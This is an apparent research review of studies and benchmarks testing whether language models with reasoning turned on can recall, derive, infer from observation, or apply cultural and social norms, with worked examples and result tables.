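On SimpleQA-Verified, about two-thirds of the improvement came just from keeping reasoning traces that mention any facts. The rest came from checking that the facts were correct, but anyone who can search the web for these background facts could usually search for the answer instead. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward traces that recall correct facts.

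### An illustration with a norm

The following case is invented. A visitor to Tehran admires a colleague's scarf, and the colleague takes it off and says, "It's yours." With thinking off, a model tells the visitor to accept warmly and bring a present the next day. An Iranian would normally treat the offer as taarof and decline. We assume the model has learned this custom, because it correctly continues a similar scene from a Persian novel.

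To test for the buffer effect, a researcher replaces the model's trace with "Let me think." repeated to the usual length. This filler contains nothing about Iran or scarves, so if the model now tells the visitor to decline, the extra computation was enough for it to recall the custom. A single "Let me think." should not have the same effect.

To test for priming, the researcher starts with the model's real trace, which might include related customs, such as Iranian shopkeepers telling customers their goods cost nothing, or guests turning down fruit when first offered it. The researcher deletes anything about what to do with the scarf, puts the rest in the prompt and turns thinking off. If the model now gives the right advice, and meaningless text of the same length doesn't help, the related customs caused the improvement.

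It still isn't clear how they made it. The shopkeeper and fruit examples are good evidence about the scarf, whereas the names of nine kings don't imply the name of the tenth. A model that had never learned what to do when someone offers an admired possession could work it out from those examples by analogy. This makes recall through priming hard to distinguish from derivation when the test is about norms. The argument that recall is the simpler explanation also loses its force, because the model has something to derive the answer from. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same list to a model that fails the encoding test. If that model did just as well, the list would be working as evidence and not as a reminder.

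### From facts to norms

Calderon and colleagues built their test to avoid the features that make manners difficult. They discarded a question if a web search produced several possible answers, if the answer depended on interpretation, or if the question needed clarification. "Should I accept the tea?" would be discarded for all three reasons, because the answer depends on who is offering, how many times they have offered, and who else is present.

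Norms also come in degrees. In the survey that Strimling and colleagues used, the average rating for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 9, so even the answer key is approximate. A model could have learned a norm and still express it badly as a number, a kind of error that has no counterpart for facts. Eriksson and colleagues list poor numerical calibration as one possible reason why models understate the differences between societies. A general reluctance to use the full scale can't be the reason, because within a single society the models spread their ratings more widely than people did. Thinking might improve calibration without helping the model recall anything, for example if the model compared the scenario with others before settling on a number.

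Even pass@k is of little use when the model can only accept or refuse. A model that guessed at random would be right at least once in five tries 97% of the time. Researchers would need to ask for open-ended replies or measure how consistently the model is right.

The biggest difference between norms and facts may be that people rarely put norms into words and, as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) notes, often can't give reasons for them. A fact in Wikipedia is written as a sentence, which a reasoning trace can repeat. If a model has learned a norm only from how characters behave in thousands of scenes, it may have no such sentence to retrieve. Priming might still work, but perhaps more through remembered scenes than through statements about etiquette.

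This also affects how to test whether a model has encoded a norm. *CultureForest* (2026) counts a norm as held if the model calls a statement of it true and the opposite statement false, which only works for norms that somebody has stated. To test unstated norms, a researcher could turn thinking off, give the model many scenes that stop just before someone responds to an offer, and measure how often it continues them as a native speaker would. One scene would not be enough, because a novelist may well want a character to be rude.

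### What direct comparisons show

Few studies compare models with and without thinking on cultural questions, and those that do mix norms with other knowledge. The most useful comparison is in *x1*, where Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models both ways on FORK, which covers food customs, and CulturalBench, which has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. The table shows the percentage correct, averaged over three runs.

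| Model | FORK, off | FORK, on | CulturalBench, off | CulturalBench, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.6 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.5 | 73.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.0 | 55.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.9 | 74.1 | 35.0 | 57.2 |

Thinking helped every model on CulturalBench. It removed about 30% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors but only 7–12% of the errors of the three Qwen3 models. The two small declines on FORK amount to one or two questions out of 184, too few to show that thinking hurt.

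The very large gains in the last two rows are misleading. Those models were trained to think before every answer, so turning thinking off makes them answer in a way they weren't trained to. Ye and colleagues later trained them further on traces the models had written themselves, which was meant to add no knowledge. With thinking still off, the Llama model's score on CulturalBench rose from 35.0% to 51.1%, so its original score must have understated its cultural knowledge.

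The traces were also less reliable than one would expect from the scores. A language model judged only 46–49% of the pieces of cultural knowledge that the Qwen3 models recalled on CulturalBench to be correct. Because the questions are closed, a model can often pick the right answer even when much of the background it recalls is false. False background is more likely to lead to a wrong answer when the question is open, such as what to do with a scarf.

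Thinking in another language seems to help. The further training taught each model to choose between English and a language associated with the culture in question. Afterwards, the Qwen3 models recalled fewer pieces of cultural knowledge per trace, but 53–57% of those pieces were correct. When a model switched languages, it fixed more old errors than it made new ones, and on cultural questions this advantage didn't shrink in larger models. Gohari Sadr and colleagues similarly found that models handle taarof much better in Persian. A model asked a question in English might get some of the same benefit by thinking in Persian.

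Other comparisons are less favourable. *CultureForest* found only modest gains from thinking, and *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that longer thinking didn't improve answers to cultural questions. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), models had to say whether one statement about Southeast Asian life supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning gave worse results than asking for the answer alone. In one case, the model treated a Sunday ordination ceremony in Thailand and people in Scout uniforms as unrelated. The right answer was a contradiction, because the uniforms would be so out of place there. In their reasoning traces, models tended to focus on small differences in wording and conclude that information was missing. The Thai example doesn't show whether the model lacked the norm or knew it and failed to use it.

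Ye and colleagues didn't sort their questions by what each model already knew, so some of their gains may come from working out answers or guessing better. The taarof scenes would allow a better test. In scenes that call for taarof, DeepSeek V3 scored 36.6% in English and 68.6% in Persian, so in at least 32% of them it gave the expected reply in Persian but not in English. If thinking recovered norms at the rate it recovers facts, a similar model trained to think would gain 13–21 points and reach 49–57% in English. A much smaller gain would suggest that thinking is worse at recovering norms than facts. A larger gain could mean that the model was working out some of the answers or had become more likely to refuse in any scene. Its replies in scenes that don't call for taarof would show whether it was refusing more.

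## Can a model work out a norm it never learned, and does that match being told it?

If a norm isn't in a model's weights, reasoning can't retrieve it, but the model might still work it out. In the Iranian taxi example, it could compare how much harm each mistake would do. How well this works depends on the norm. A simpler alternative is for someone who knows the norm to state it in the prompt.

### Norms with a purpose and norms that could have been otherwise

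Suppose a guest arrives late at a wedding in a country whose customs she doesn't know, and the couple are exchanging vows in front of a silent room. She wants to congratulate them, but she can work out that she should wait at the back, because the other guests want to hear the vows, walking to the front would distract them, and the couple can't easily repeat the moment. Neither she nor a language model would need to know anything about the country to work this out.

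Later she wonders how much money to give the couple. Guests in China traditionally give an even sum because good things come in pairs, while guests in Japan traditionally avoid even sums because a couple could split them equally. Both reasons make sense once she knows the custom, but she couldn't have used either to work out which custom to expect. A model with no information about either country could write an equally convincing reasoning trace for either answer.

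According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts hold that the nature of things, general rational considerations, and universal features of human bodies and minds don't determine which convention a group adopts. A model that tries to derive a norm has little else to reason from, and it can't work out from these alone which convention the group adopted.

Reasoning can still work out part of a norm. David Hume described two men in a rowing boat who must row in time with each other to get anywhere, and who do so without any explicit agreement. Someone who had never seen them could deduce that they pull together, but not how fast. Similarly, one can deduce that people need some recognised way to greet each other or to show that they are in mourning, but not that they shake hands or wear black to funerals. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*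 attributes those two customs to historical accident.

Even one person can have conventions, according to *Convention for One Thought*, because people need to coordinate with their past and future selves. Someone who always hangs her keys on the left-hand hook will know where to look tomorrow. A household robot could deduce that the keys have a usual place, but it would have to find out which hook they go on.

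### Rules that benefit nobody directly

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, describe rules that are even harder to work out. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit. They call it silly if it doesn't, as with a dress code that requires people to cover their heads in public. Others may take offence at a bare head and punish it, but it leaves no one materially worse off. Rules that are silly in this sense can still mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

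Silly rules differ from Lewis's conventions, such as driving on the right, which is arbitrary but important because a driver who ignores it endangers others. A reasoner can at least start from the problem that such a convention solves, but a silly rule solves no problem of that kind.

Their main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men smoke every part of an arrow over a grill, including the feathers, and keep the finished arrows warm. They use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. A system that reasoned only from what makes an arrow work would stop warming the arrows and might use bright feathers. One Awá man makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

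Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled why a group might have such rules. In their model, members don't know how many of the others are willing to punish rule-breaking. Each encounter that falls under a rule gives them some evidence, and silly rules provide many more encounters. In simulations of groups of 100, when silly rules were a small enough burden, groups with many of them held together better after a false alarm about enforcement and broke up faster when enforcement had really declined. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

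If this theory is right, a reasoner could predict that most societies will have some silly rules. But the theory would work equally well if the Awá allowed only bright feathers.

Many norms are partly arbitrary and partly useful. Religious rules about food and hygiene may have survived because they happened to protect people from disease. In Afghanistan, people use the left hand for hygiene and the right for eating, waving and offering things. A model could deduce that people shouldn't eat with the hand they use for washing, and it might guess that they eat with the right because most people are right-handed. But hygiene gives it no reason to expect that waving with the left hand is rude.

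### A test built on three norms at a time

The Afghan rule about hands comes from an item in *CultureForest*, a benchmark of 5,378 items about 53 countries and regions. The items cover eight areas of life, including greetings, business, religion and naming. Each item depends on three norms from the same country and topic. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, the online guide that NormAd-ETI also uses.

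In the Afghan item, a young man who has been studying abroad sees his female cousin at a family engagement party in Kabul. He has met some of the guests only briefly. How should he greet her without words? The three norms concern which hand to use, physical contact between men and women, and winking. In the first option, he offers his left hand. In the second, he offers his right hand but also touches her shoulder, and in the third, he winks. In the correct option, he stops at a comfortable distance, puts his right hand on his chest and smiles.

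Each item has three options that each break one norm and a fourth that follows all three. GPT-4.1 wrote the items in several steps. In one, it gave each violation a friendly motive, so the wink supposedly conveys warmth. In another, it removed words such as "rude" that would have revealed the answer. A model therefore can't rely on the tone of the description. Human reviewers found that the options followed the intended pattern exactly in 97.7% of cases.

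The researchers tested models at three levels of difficulty:

- *Easy*: the model picks the best of the four options.
- *Medium*: the model judges each option separately and gets credit only if all four judgments are right. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time.
- *Hard*: the model answers in its own words, without seeing any options. A small model trained for the purpose judges whether the answer satisfies, violates or doesn't address each norm, and the total runs from −100 to 100.

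The table gives average scores over three attempts.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 53 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94 | 25 | 51 |
| OpenAI o3 | 92 | 51 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 52 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 95 | 53 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 94 | 49 | 45 |

The Easy scores probably overstate what the models know. A model that compares four ways of greeting a cousin can choose the most reserved one without knowing any Afghan norm. The Medium scores understate it, because a model that misjudges one of the four options gets no credit. If GPT-5.2's mistakes were independent, a score of 53% would mean it judged about 85% of the options correctly.

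In the Hard setting, models almost never recommended breaking a norm. GPT-5.2 did so for about 0.5% of the strict norms, but it failed to address another 33%. The scoring penalises these omissions, although a sensible person explaining how to greet a cousin might well not mention winking. The Hard score therefore measures how complete an answer is as well as whether the advice is good.

### What thinking added

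Larger models did consistently better on *CultureForest*, but thinking brought only modest gains. The researchers suggest that these questions depend more on recalling knowledge than mathematics or programming questions do.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model in the main results that appears both with and without thinking, and its average score was slightly lower with thinking at all three levels. But in the Medium setting, the share of items it got right at least once in three attempts rose from 55% to 62%. Thinking apparently made its answers more varied, so it could get more items right but did so less reliably. By contrast, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models more consistent on facts.

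Scores also differed greatly between countries and regions. In the Medium setting, leading models scored 29 to 55 percentage points higher in their best region than in their worst. The researchers report that thinking slightly widened these gaps in the Easy and Medium settings. One would expect this if thinking mostly helps models recall norms, since it would help most where they had learned most. But Claude Sonnet 4's gap in the Medium setting shrank from 48 points to 38 with thinking on.

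### Separating knowledge from its use

The researchers wanted to know how much of a model's score depends on having the norms. They used their true-or-false test to find out which norms each model knew, then broke down accuracy by how many of an item's three norms that was:

P(correct) = Σ P(correct | share of norms known) × P(share known)

The formula takes the model's accuracy on items with each possible share (none, a third, two-thirds or all), multiplies it by how common those items are, then adds the results. The numbers below are invented to show how it works.

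| Norms known | Share of items | Accuracy on these items | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| One | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| Two | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| All three | 40% | 60% | 24 points |
| Total | 100% | | 44% |

This imaginary model could reach 60% overall accuracy in two ways. It could learn every missing norm but use norms no better than before, which would give it 60% accuracy on all items. Or it could learn no new norms but stop making mistakes on the items where it already knew all three, which would raise the last row's contribution from 24 points to 40.

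Successful derivation would show up mainly in the first row. Suppose thinking doubled the model's accuracy on items where it knew none of the norms, from 20% to 40%. That would be strong evidence that reasoning can replace missing knowledge, but the total would rise only from 44% to 46%. So the overall gain from thinking could be small even if the gain was large on the few items that matter most for this question.

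For the real models, the researchers compared items where a model knew at least two of the three norms with items where it knew at most one. The leading models were always more accurate when they knew more of the norms. Knowing the norms made almost no difference in the smallest Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, but a clear difference in those with 4 billion or more. GPT-5.2 knew the smallest share of the norms among the leading models but had the highest accuracy, so knowing more norms doesn't guarantee better judgments.

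### Right answers without the norms

Larger models also did better on the items where they knew at most one of the three norms, which suggests that they weren't just guessing. But success on these items is weaker evidence that they worked out the missing norms than it seems. A model that knows one norm can use it to reject one of the wrong options. It may also know a norm but fail to recognise it in the Cultural Atlas's wording.

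The researchers describe three such successes in detail, and they turn out to be quite different from one another.

In the first, friends meet at a café in Kyiv, and a man called Maksym asks whether they should greet people in a particular order. According to the Cultural Atlas, Ukrainians have no set order. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly judged his behaviour inappropriate, partly because it would be odd to propose an order in such a relaxed group. The model worked this out from the scene. But it also objected that Maksym told a woman his name when they had already met in passing. That reason was wrong, because another of the item's norms is that people introduce themselves by first name in casual settings.

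The second case is closer to the late wedding guest. A foreign businessperson in Nepal asks for a lower price after a senior manager has formally confirmed the deal. The relevant norm is not to keep negotiating once both sides have agreed on price and terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that reopening the deal would be a sign of bad faith and could embarrass the manager. Recognizing the bad faith requires no knowledge of Nepal, because agreements are of little use anywhere if one side can immediately reopen them.

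The third case shows recall rather than derivation. A Filipino woman leaves her mother's maiden name off a passport application because she thinks it doesn't matter for someone born abroad. Qwen3.5-27B rejected this because it recalled that the Philippine authorities require the name. It had evidently learned the rule, or something very close to it, even though it hadn't passed the test for knowledge of the item's norms.

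All three cases involve behaviour that the model was supposed to reject, as do three-quarters of the benchmark's options. A model that simply tends to reject behaviour will therefore often seem to understand the norms. The two cases where the model derived a norm did not depend on an arbitrary choice, such as which hand to use. The argument from conventions predicts this, but two cases are far too few to confirm it.

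### Being told which mug to pass

Stating a norm in the prompt can help a model far more than thinking does. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested this with requests that are ambiguous unless one knows a norm. For example, someone asks for a mug in a shared kitchen that has one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. They probably mean the clean mug if they want a drink, and a dirty one if they are washing up.

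Their benchmark, SNIC, contains 9,000 such scenes. The scenes cover seven norms, such as cooking with clean tools and not serving with decorative items, and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to deal with a hazard or a dirty item first. For some of the 12 models, the table shows the percentage of scenes in which the model picked the expected object, first without the norms and then with all of them listed in the prompt. In both conditions the prompt also described the scene in a formal notation, which made little difference on average.

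| Model | Norms not listed | Norms listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 38.7 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3 3B | 12.0 | 26.6 |
| Average of all 12 models | 44.1 | 70.5 |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that models don't have a strong knowledge of implicit norms but can follow them when someone states them. The evidence supports the claim about following stated norms well, at least for the larger models. The claim about missing knowledge is doubtful, because norms of this kind are the easiest to derive. For example, GPT-4.1 very likely knew that people prefer to drink from clean mugs.

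The researchers' study of people suggests another explanation. They showed 210 people 120 scenes and kept the 51 in which the expected object received the most votes or tied for the most. Even in these scenes, people picked only the expected object in half of responses and picked it along with other objects in another third. GPT-4.1's score of about 60% without the list may therefore reflect ambiguity in the requests, although the model had to choose a single object and the people didn't. The list told models how to interpret the requests as well as what the norms were.

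Listing the norms also changes what a test measures. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) remark that stating a norm would reduce the problem of learning it to instruction-following. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right mug, but it means the jump from 60% to almost 100% isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 could have discovered the norms by itself.

### Being told what most people think

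In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) gave norms to models that reason before answering. They asked each model to answer questions from the World Values Survey as someone from a particular country would. The survey asks people in many countries about subjects such as family and religion. Each model's score measured how close its answers came to that country's most common answers, averaged over 18 countries, with 100 as a perfect match.

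To produce the norms, a model read five questions on a topic together with a country's most common answers. It wrote a norm for each question and then summarised them. The researchers put these norms in the prompt when they asked other questions on the same topic, so the model still had to reason from them. One of the American norms was that most Americans believe in life after death. Many of the others are also closer to summaries of opinion than to standards that people hold one another to.

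With these norms in the prompt, the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rose from 65.55 to 68.24, a gain of 2.69 points. The first norm alone brought about half of this gain, according to Wang and colleagues. Other ways of helping the same model did less:

| Help given to the 14B model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Norms it wrote from the country and topic alone | 0.85 |
| Norms it wrote from the most common survey answers | 2.69 |
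| Norms it wrote from all the answers, ranked by popularity | 0.39 |
| The survey questions and answers themselves, without norms | 1.66 |
| Further training on reasoning that used the norms | 1.18 to 1.35 |

The first row is the closest to what a model can do by thinking. The model had no survey data, so it could write down only what it already knew or could work out about the country. This helped about a third as much as norms based on real survey answers. Stating the norms explicitly also seems to have helped, because the raw survey questions and answers contained the same information but raised the score less. In the two smaller models tested, the raw questions and answers lowered the score.

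A model also benefits when a more capable model writes the norms. The smallest model, with 7 billion (7B) parameters, gained 0.44 points from norms it wrote itself and about 2 points from norms written by the 14B model. Training the norms into the 14B model worked less well than putting them in the prompt, but the training used only 65 questions per country.

Wang and colleagues also gave the 14B model's norms to ordinary models built from the same base models as two of their reasoning models. This lets us roughly compare being told norms with being trained to reason.

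| Model | Without norms | With norms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, ordinary | 66.56 | 68.86 |
| Qwen 14B, trained to reason | 65.55 | 68.24 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 62.96 | 64.10 |
| Llama 8B, trained to reason | 64.13 | 65.60 |

The norms helped all four models. Without them, the reasoning version did better than the ordinary one for Llama and worse for Qwen. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make better use of norms, since these models gained slightly more from them. But the difference in gains is less than half a point in both pairs, and the ordinary Qwen model still had the highest score. The two versions of each model also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

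One of their examples shows how derivation can go wrong. In the survey, most Americans say they would not like to have drug addicts as neighbours. Before any extra training, the 14B model's reasoning focused on empathy and compassion, and it answered that it wouldn't mind. It had worked out what a kind person might say instead of what most Americans say. After training with the norms, its trace referred to American concerns about health and safety, and its answer leaned towards the majority's.

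General principles mislead most when a group's expectations differ from what an outsider would consider kind or sensible, which is also when people most need advice.

### Is the problem knowledge or its use?

*CultureForest* favours the explanation that large models make mistakes about manners mainly because they fail to apply norms they already know. Putting an item's three norms in the prompt always raised accuracy, but the gains stopped growing as models got larger. The leading models all gained about the same amount, so their ranking changed little. If missing knowledge were the main problem, GPT-5.2 should have gained the most, because it knew the fewest norms to begin with.

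But a model may fail to use a norm either because it doesn't recall it or because it misapplies it. For example, it may recognise that a statement about Afghan handshakes is true but not recall it when given a story about a party in Kabul. Putting the norm in the prompt solves the recall problem, but as with the hints in SAGE, some of the improvement may come from supplying knowledge the model lacked. The remaining mistakes must come from misapplying the norms, unless the answer key is wrong.

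The Kabul item shows why a norm can be hard to apply even when its full text is available, which is the difficulty Ryle saw in applying maxims. Under the norm about physical contact, men and women shouldn't touch after an initial handshake when they are with people they don't know well. Friendly touching between relatives is fine at home. The party is in a private home, and some of the guests are near-strangers. The benchmark reasonably counts a hand on the cousin's shoulder as a violation, but a careful reader could defend the other answer from the same paragraph.

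SNIC's norms, by contrast, are single short sentences, and GPT-4.1 applied them almost perfectly. Several smaller models still failed on a third or more of the scenes when given the norms. Llama-3 3B picked the expected object 33.7% of the time from a plain description of the scene, and did worse when given the list of norms and the formal notation. Knowing a simple norm is therefore nearly enough for a capable model, but weaker models and more complicated norms leave more room for mistakes.

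Thinking should help models apply norms more than discover them, because a model can use its reasoning trace to compare each part of a norm with the scene. None of these studies tests this directly. *CultureForest* has most of what such a test would need, since it identifies which norms each model knows and runs models with and without thinking. The test could measure the gain from thinking separately on items where the model knows none of the norms, items where it knows all of them, and items where the prompt supplies them. It could also separate norms with an evident purpose from arbitrary ones. If the argument from conventions is right, thinking should help with some of the missing norms that have a purpose and hardly at all with the arbitrary ones.

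For arbitrary norms, one accurate sentence in the prompt helps a model more than any amount of reasoning. But a model that follows the norms it is given may also follow false ones, and someone has to know the norm to state it. A visitor who asks a model how to behave in Tehran usually doesn't know the norm, though she may be able to describe what the people around her are doing.

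## Can a model infer a group's unstated norms by watching the group?

Watching a group can give a language model evidence of arbitrary norms that it couldn't derive from general principles. Suppose a visitor to Tehran tells a model that all six guests at last night's dinner turned down the food twice before taking any. No general principle favours two refusals over one or three, but the guests' behaviour is evidence that the norm is two.

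Such examples still fit more than one rule, as Wittgenstein's number series does. The guests may have refused twice because the host was elderly, or because one guest refused twice and the rest copied her.

A model that has observed a group still has to notice when a norm applies, identify it, and act on it. It can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. There is much stronger evidence that explicit reasoning helps models act on a norm than that it helps them notice or identify one.

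### Noticing that there is a norm

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether models can pick up a group's norms from a chat. Each of its 38 invented chats has one hidden norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", deflecting praise, or naming a concrete risk before agreeing to a plan. A chat has about 27 messages, and only two or three of them show someone following the norm. The tested model writes the next message as a group member, and a second model judges whether that message follows the norm. Each model answered three times per chat and passed if at least two replies followed the norm.

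The researchers wanted chats in which a generic, polite reply would fail, so they gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview each chat without the demonstrations and discarded the chat if the model's reply followed the norm anyway.

They compared four prompts. The ordinary one only asked for the next message, and models succeeded in 33.2% of chats on average. The average barely changed when the prompt told models to reply only to the latest message (32.6%) or to use the earlier conversation to understand the tone, relationships and "local habits" (32.2%). The fourth prompt added that there "may be a repeated local pattern or norm present in the conversation", which raised the average to 46.1%.

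| Chats in which the model followed the norm | Ordinary prompt | Told a norm may be present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for about four-fifths of the average gain. With the hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 18 of the 24 chats it had failed and still succeeded in all the others. Winiarek and colleagues also count how many of the other models' correct replies became incorrect with the hint, but some of these counts don't match their accuracy table.

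The two models that gained most from the hint must have been able to find the norm and follow it, because the hint didn't say what the norm was or which messages showed it. Their main difficulty was evidently that they had lacked a reason to treat the earlier messages as a guide to their own reply. During development, the researchers also tried a prompt that told models to find earlier messages like the latest one and imitate the replies to them. Scores with such prompts could come close to the maximum.

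Some models may have scored low even though they noticed the norm. One of the hidden norms is to greet bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm, and a model might see the pattern but still prefer to be kind. The hint would then work more like permission to be sarcastic. The replies alone can't show whether a model noticed the norm, but if it mentioned the pattern in its reasoning trace and then didn't follow it, that would be a good clue that it had.

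The test is small. Each chat is worth 2.6 percentage points, so Claude Opus 4.8's gain is four chats. The 95% interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the hint runs from 71.1% to 94.7%. The judge was also a Gemini model, but the overall pattern was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the Gemini result. A human checked 100 of the Gemini judge's verdicts and agreed with 85. Most of the disagreements were over replies that the judge had wrongly failed.

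The screening is a more serious concern because the researchers selected chats that a Gemini model got wrong by default. This may have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary score and left it more room to improve. Claude Fable 5 had no part in the screening or the judging, so its 34-point gain is more convincing.

A norm should be easier to notice when the group objects to a breach. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested six models in live chats, with 1,000 chats per model and up to eight turns per chat. Gemini 3 Flash played the other group members, who followed a hidden norm and reacted when the tested model broke it. After a reproach, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down within three turns 84.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7% of the time, compared with 57.6–71.9% for the four open-weight models. Models backed down more often after a direct rebuke (80.4%) than after mockery (61.4%), perhaps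 because they don't always recognise irony as criticism.

But a model can back down just by apologizing, without knowing what it did wrong. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore also checked whether models that had seen the norm demonstrated more often before their first breach broke it less afterward. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. It was close to zero for the other four models. So the stronger models learned something from watching, but not much.

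### Identifying the norm

Groups also have habits that nobody enforces. Suppose everyone in a chat answers in one word, and one member always adds a smiley. A newcomer who copies both habits will fit in, but she will have learned a rule about smileys that doesn't exist. To learn that the smiley is optional, she would need to see that nobody minds a one-word reply without it.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether models can make this distinction, using invented norms that no model could have learned in training. Two GPT-5 Nano models form the group and discuss difficult exam questions while following a norm, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose answers improve when it can read the members' reasoning. Over 50 questions, it mostly watches at first and then takes part more often. If its message breaks the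 norm, the members reply "No response." and share nothing.

The researchers compared five designs for the newcomer:

- *Memory only*: the newcomer's prompt contains a record of its last ten discussions.
- *Direct edit*: a second model rewrites the newcomer's draft to match the way the members write, without ever stating a rule.
- *Infer and edit*: the second model writes down the rule in one or two sentences, then rewrites the draft to follow it.
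- *Theory of mind*: the second model estimates what the newcomer and each member believe about the norm, and whether the members are enforcing it, before revising the rule.
- *Contrastive*: the second model compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal, and looks for the difference.

The second model was GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B. With memory only, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet. The other designs did much better, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need a separate component for learning norms. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompts also differed. The memory-only prompt just tells the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others won't engage. The prompts for the other designs mention a hidden norm or ask for a message consistent with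 the transcripts. Some of the gain may therefore be the same effect that the hint had in the group chats.

Writing down the rule first didn't reliably help. Direct edit, which never states a rule, was the strongest design, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer and edit, which does state the rule first, reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong rule causes errors in every message based on it.

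More elaborate inference may do better than a single guess. In a smaller comparison using Qwen3 8B with its built-in thinking switched off, the theory-of-mind method reached 20% and the infer-and-edit method reached 2%. Theory of mind used five model calls to update its rule, while infer and edit used one. Adding calls that estimated how the members saw the newcomer changed the result by only about a percentage point. But this comparison covered only six norms, and the results varied greatly between them.

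### Copying the habits too

When the researchers gave individual members harmless habits, the newcomer copied these along with the norm. The combinations of design and model that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the rule the second model wrote down also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

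Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no drawback, since it gets the newcomer into the discussion. To add a drawback, the researchers limited replies to 200 words, told the models about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, that left less room for an answer. Children tend to drop pointless actions when copying them has a drawback. The models didn't become more selective, and both their accuracy and their norm-following fell steeply. For Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three, both fell by more than half.

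Wynn and colleagues suggest that models reproduce patterns that come easily to them without working out which ones the group enforces. The limited evidence available to the models may also be part of the reason. A refused newcomer's messages usually lack both the habits and the norm, so comparing them with the members' messages doesn't separate the two. The most useful test would be to send a message with the lightning bolt but no sonnet and see whether the members answer. The designs don't deliberately run such tests and only rewrite each message to fit their current guess. The models still had some evidence, since a habit that only one member has is unlikely to be a group norm. The contrastive and theory of mind designs, which use the refusals, did copy somewhat less.

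### Watching compared with being told

Larger models identify arbitrary norms more often than smaller ones, but they still do far worse than when they are told the norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated café, where they had to reach a seat or the counter and then leave. The other customers followed one of 50 hidden norms, such as leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or queueing in a zigzag. A red cross appeared on anyone who broke the norm, and at least one customer kept breaking it so that the models had violations to observe.

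The model had 200 steps to form a written guess about the norm. It then acted on its final guess in new scenes, and succeeded only if it finished its task without ever breaking the norm. The researchers arranged these scenes so that the shortest route always broke the norm.

| Success rate | Where one may go | How and when to move | Queueing | Sharing seats, doors and space | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
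| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |

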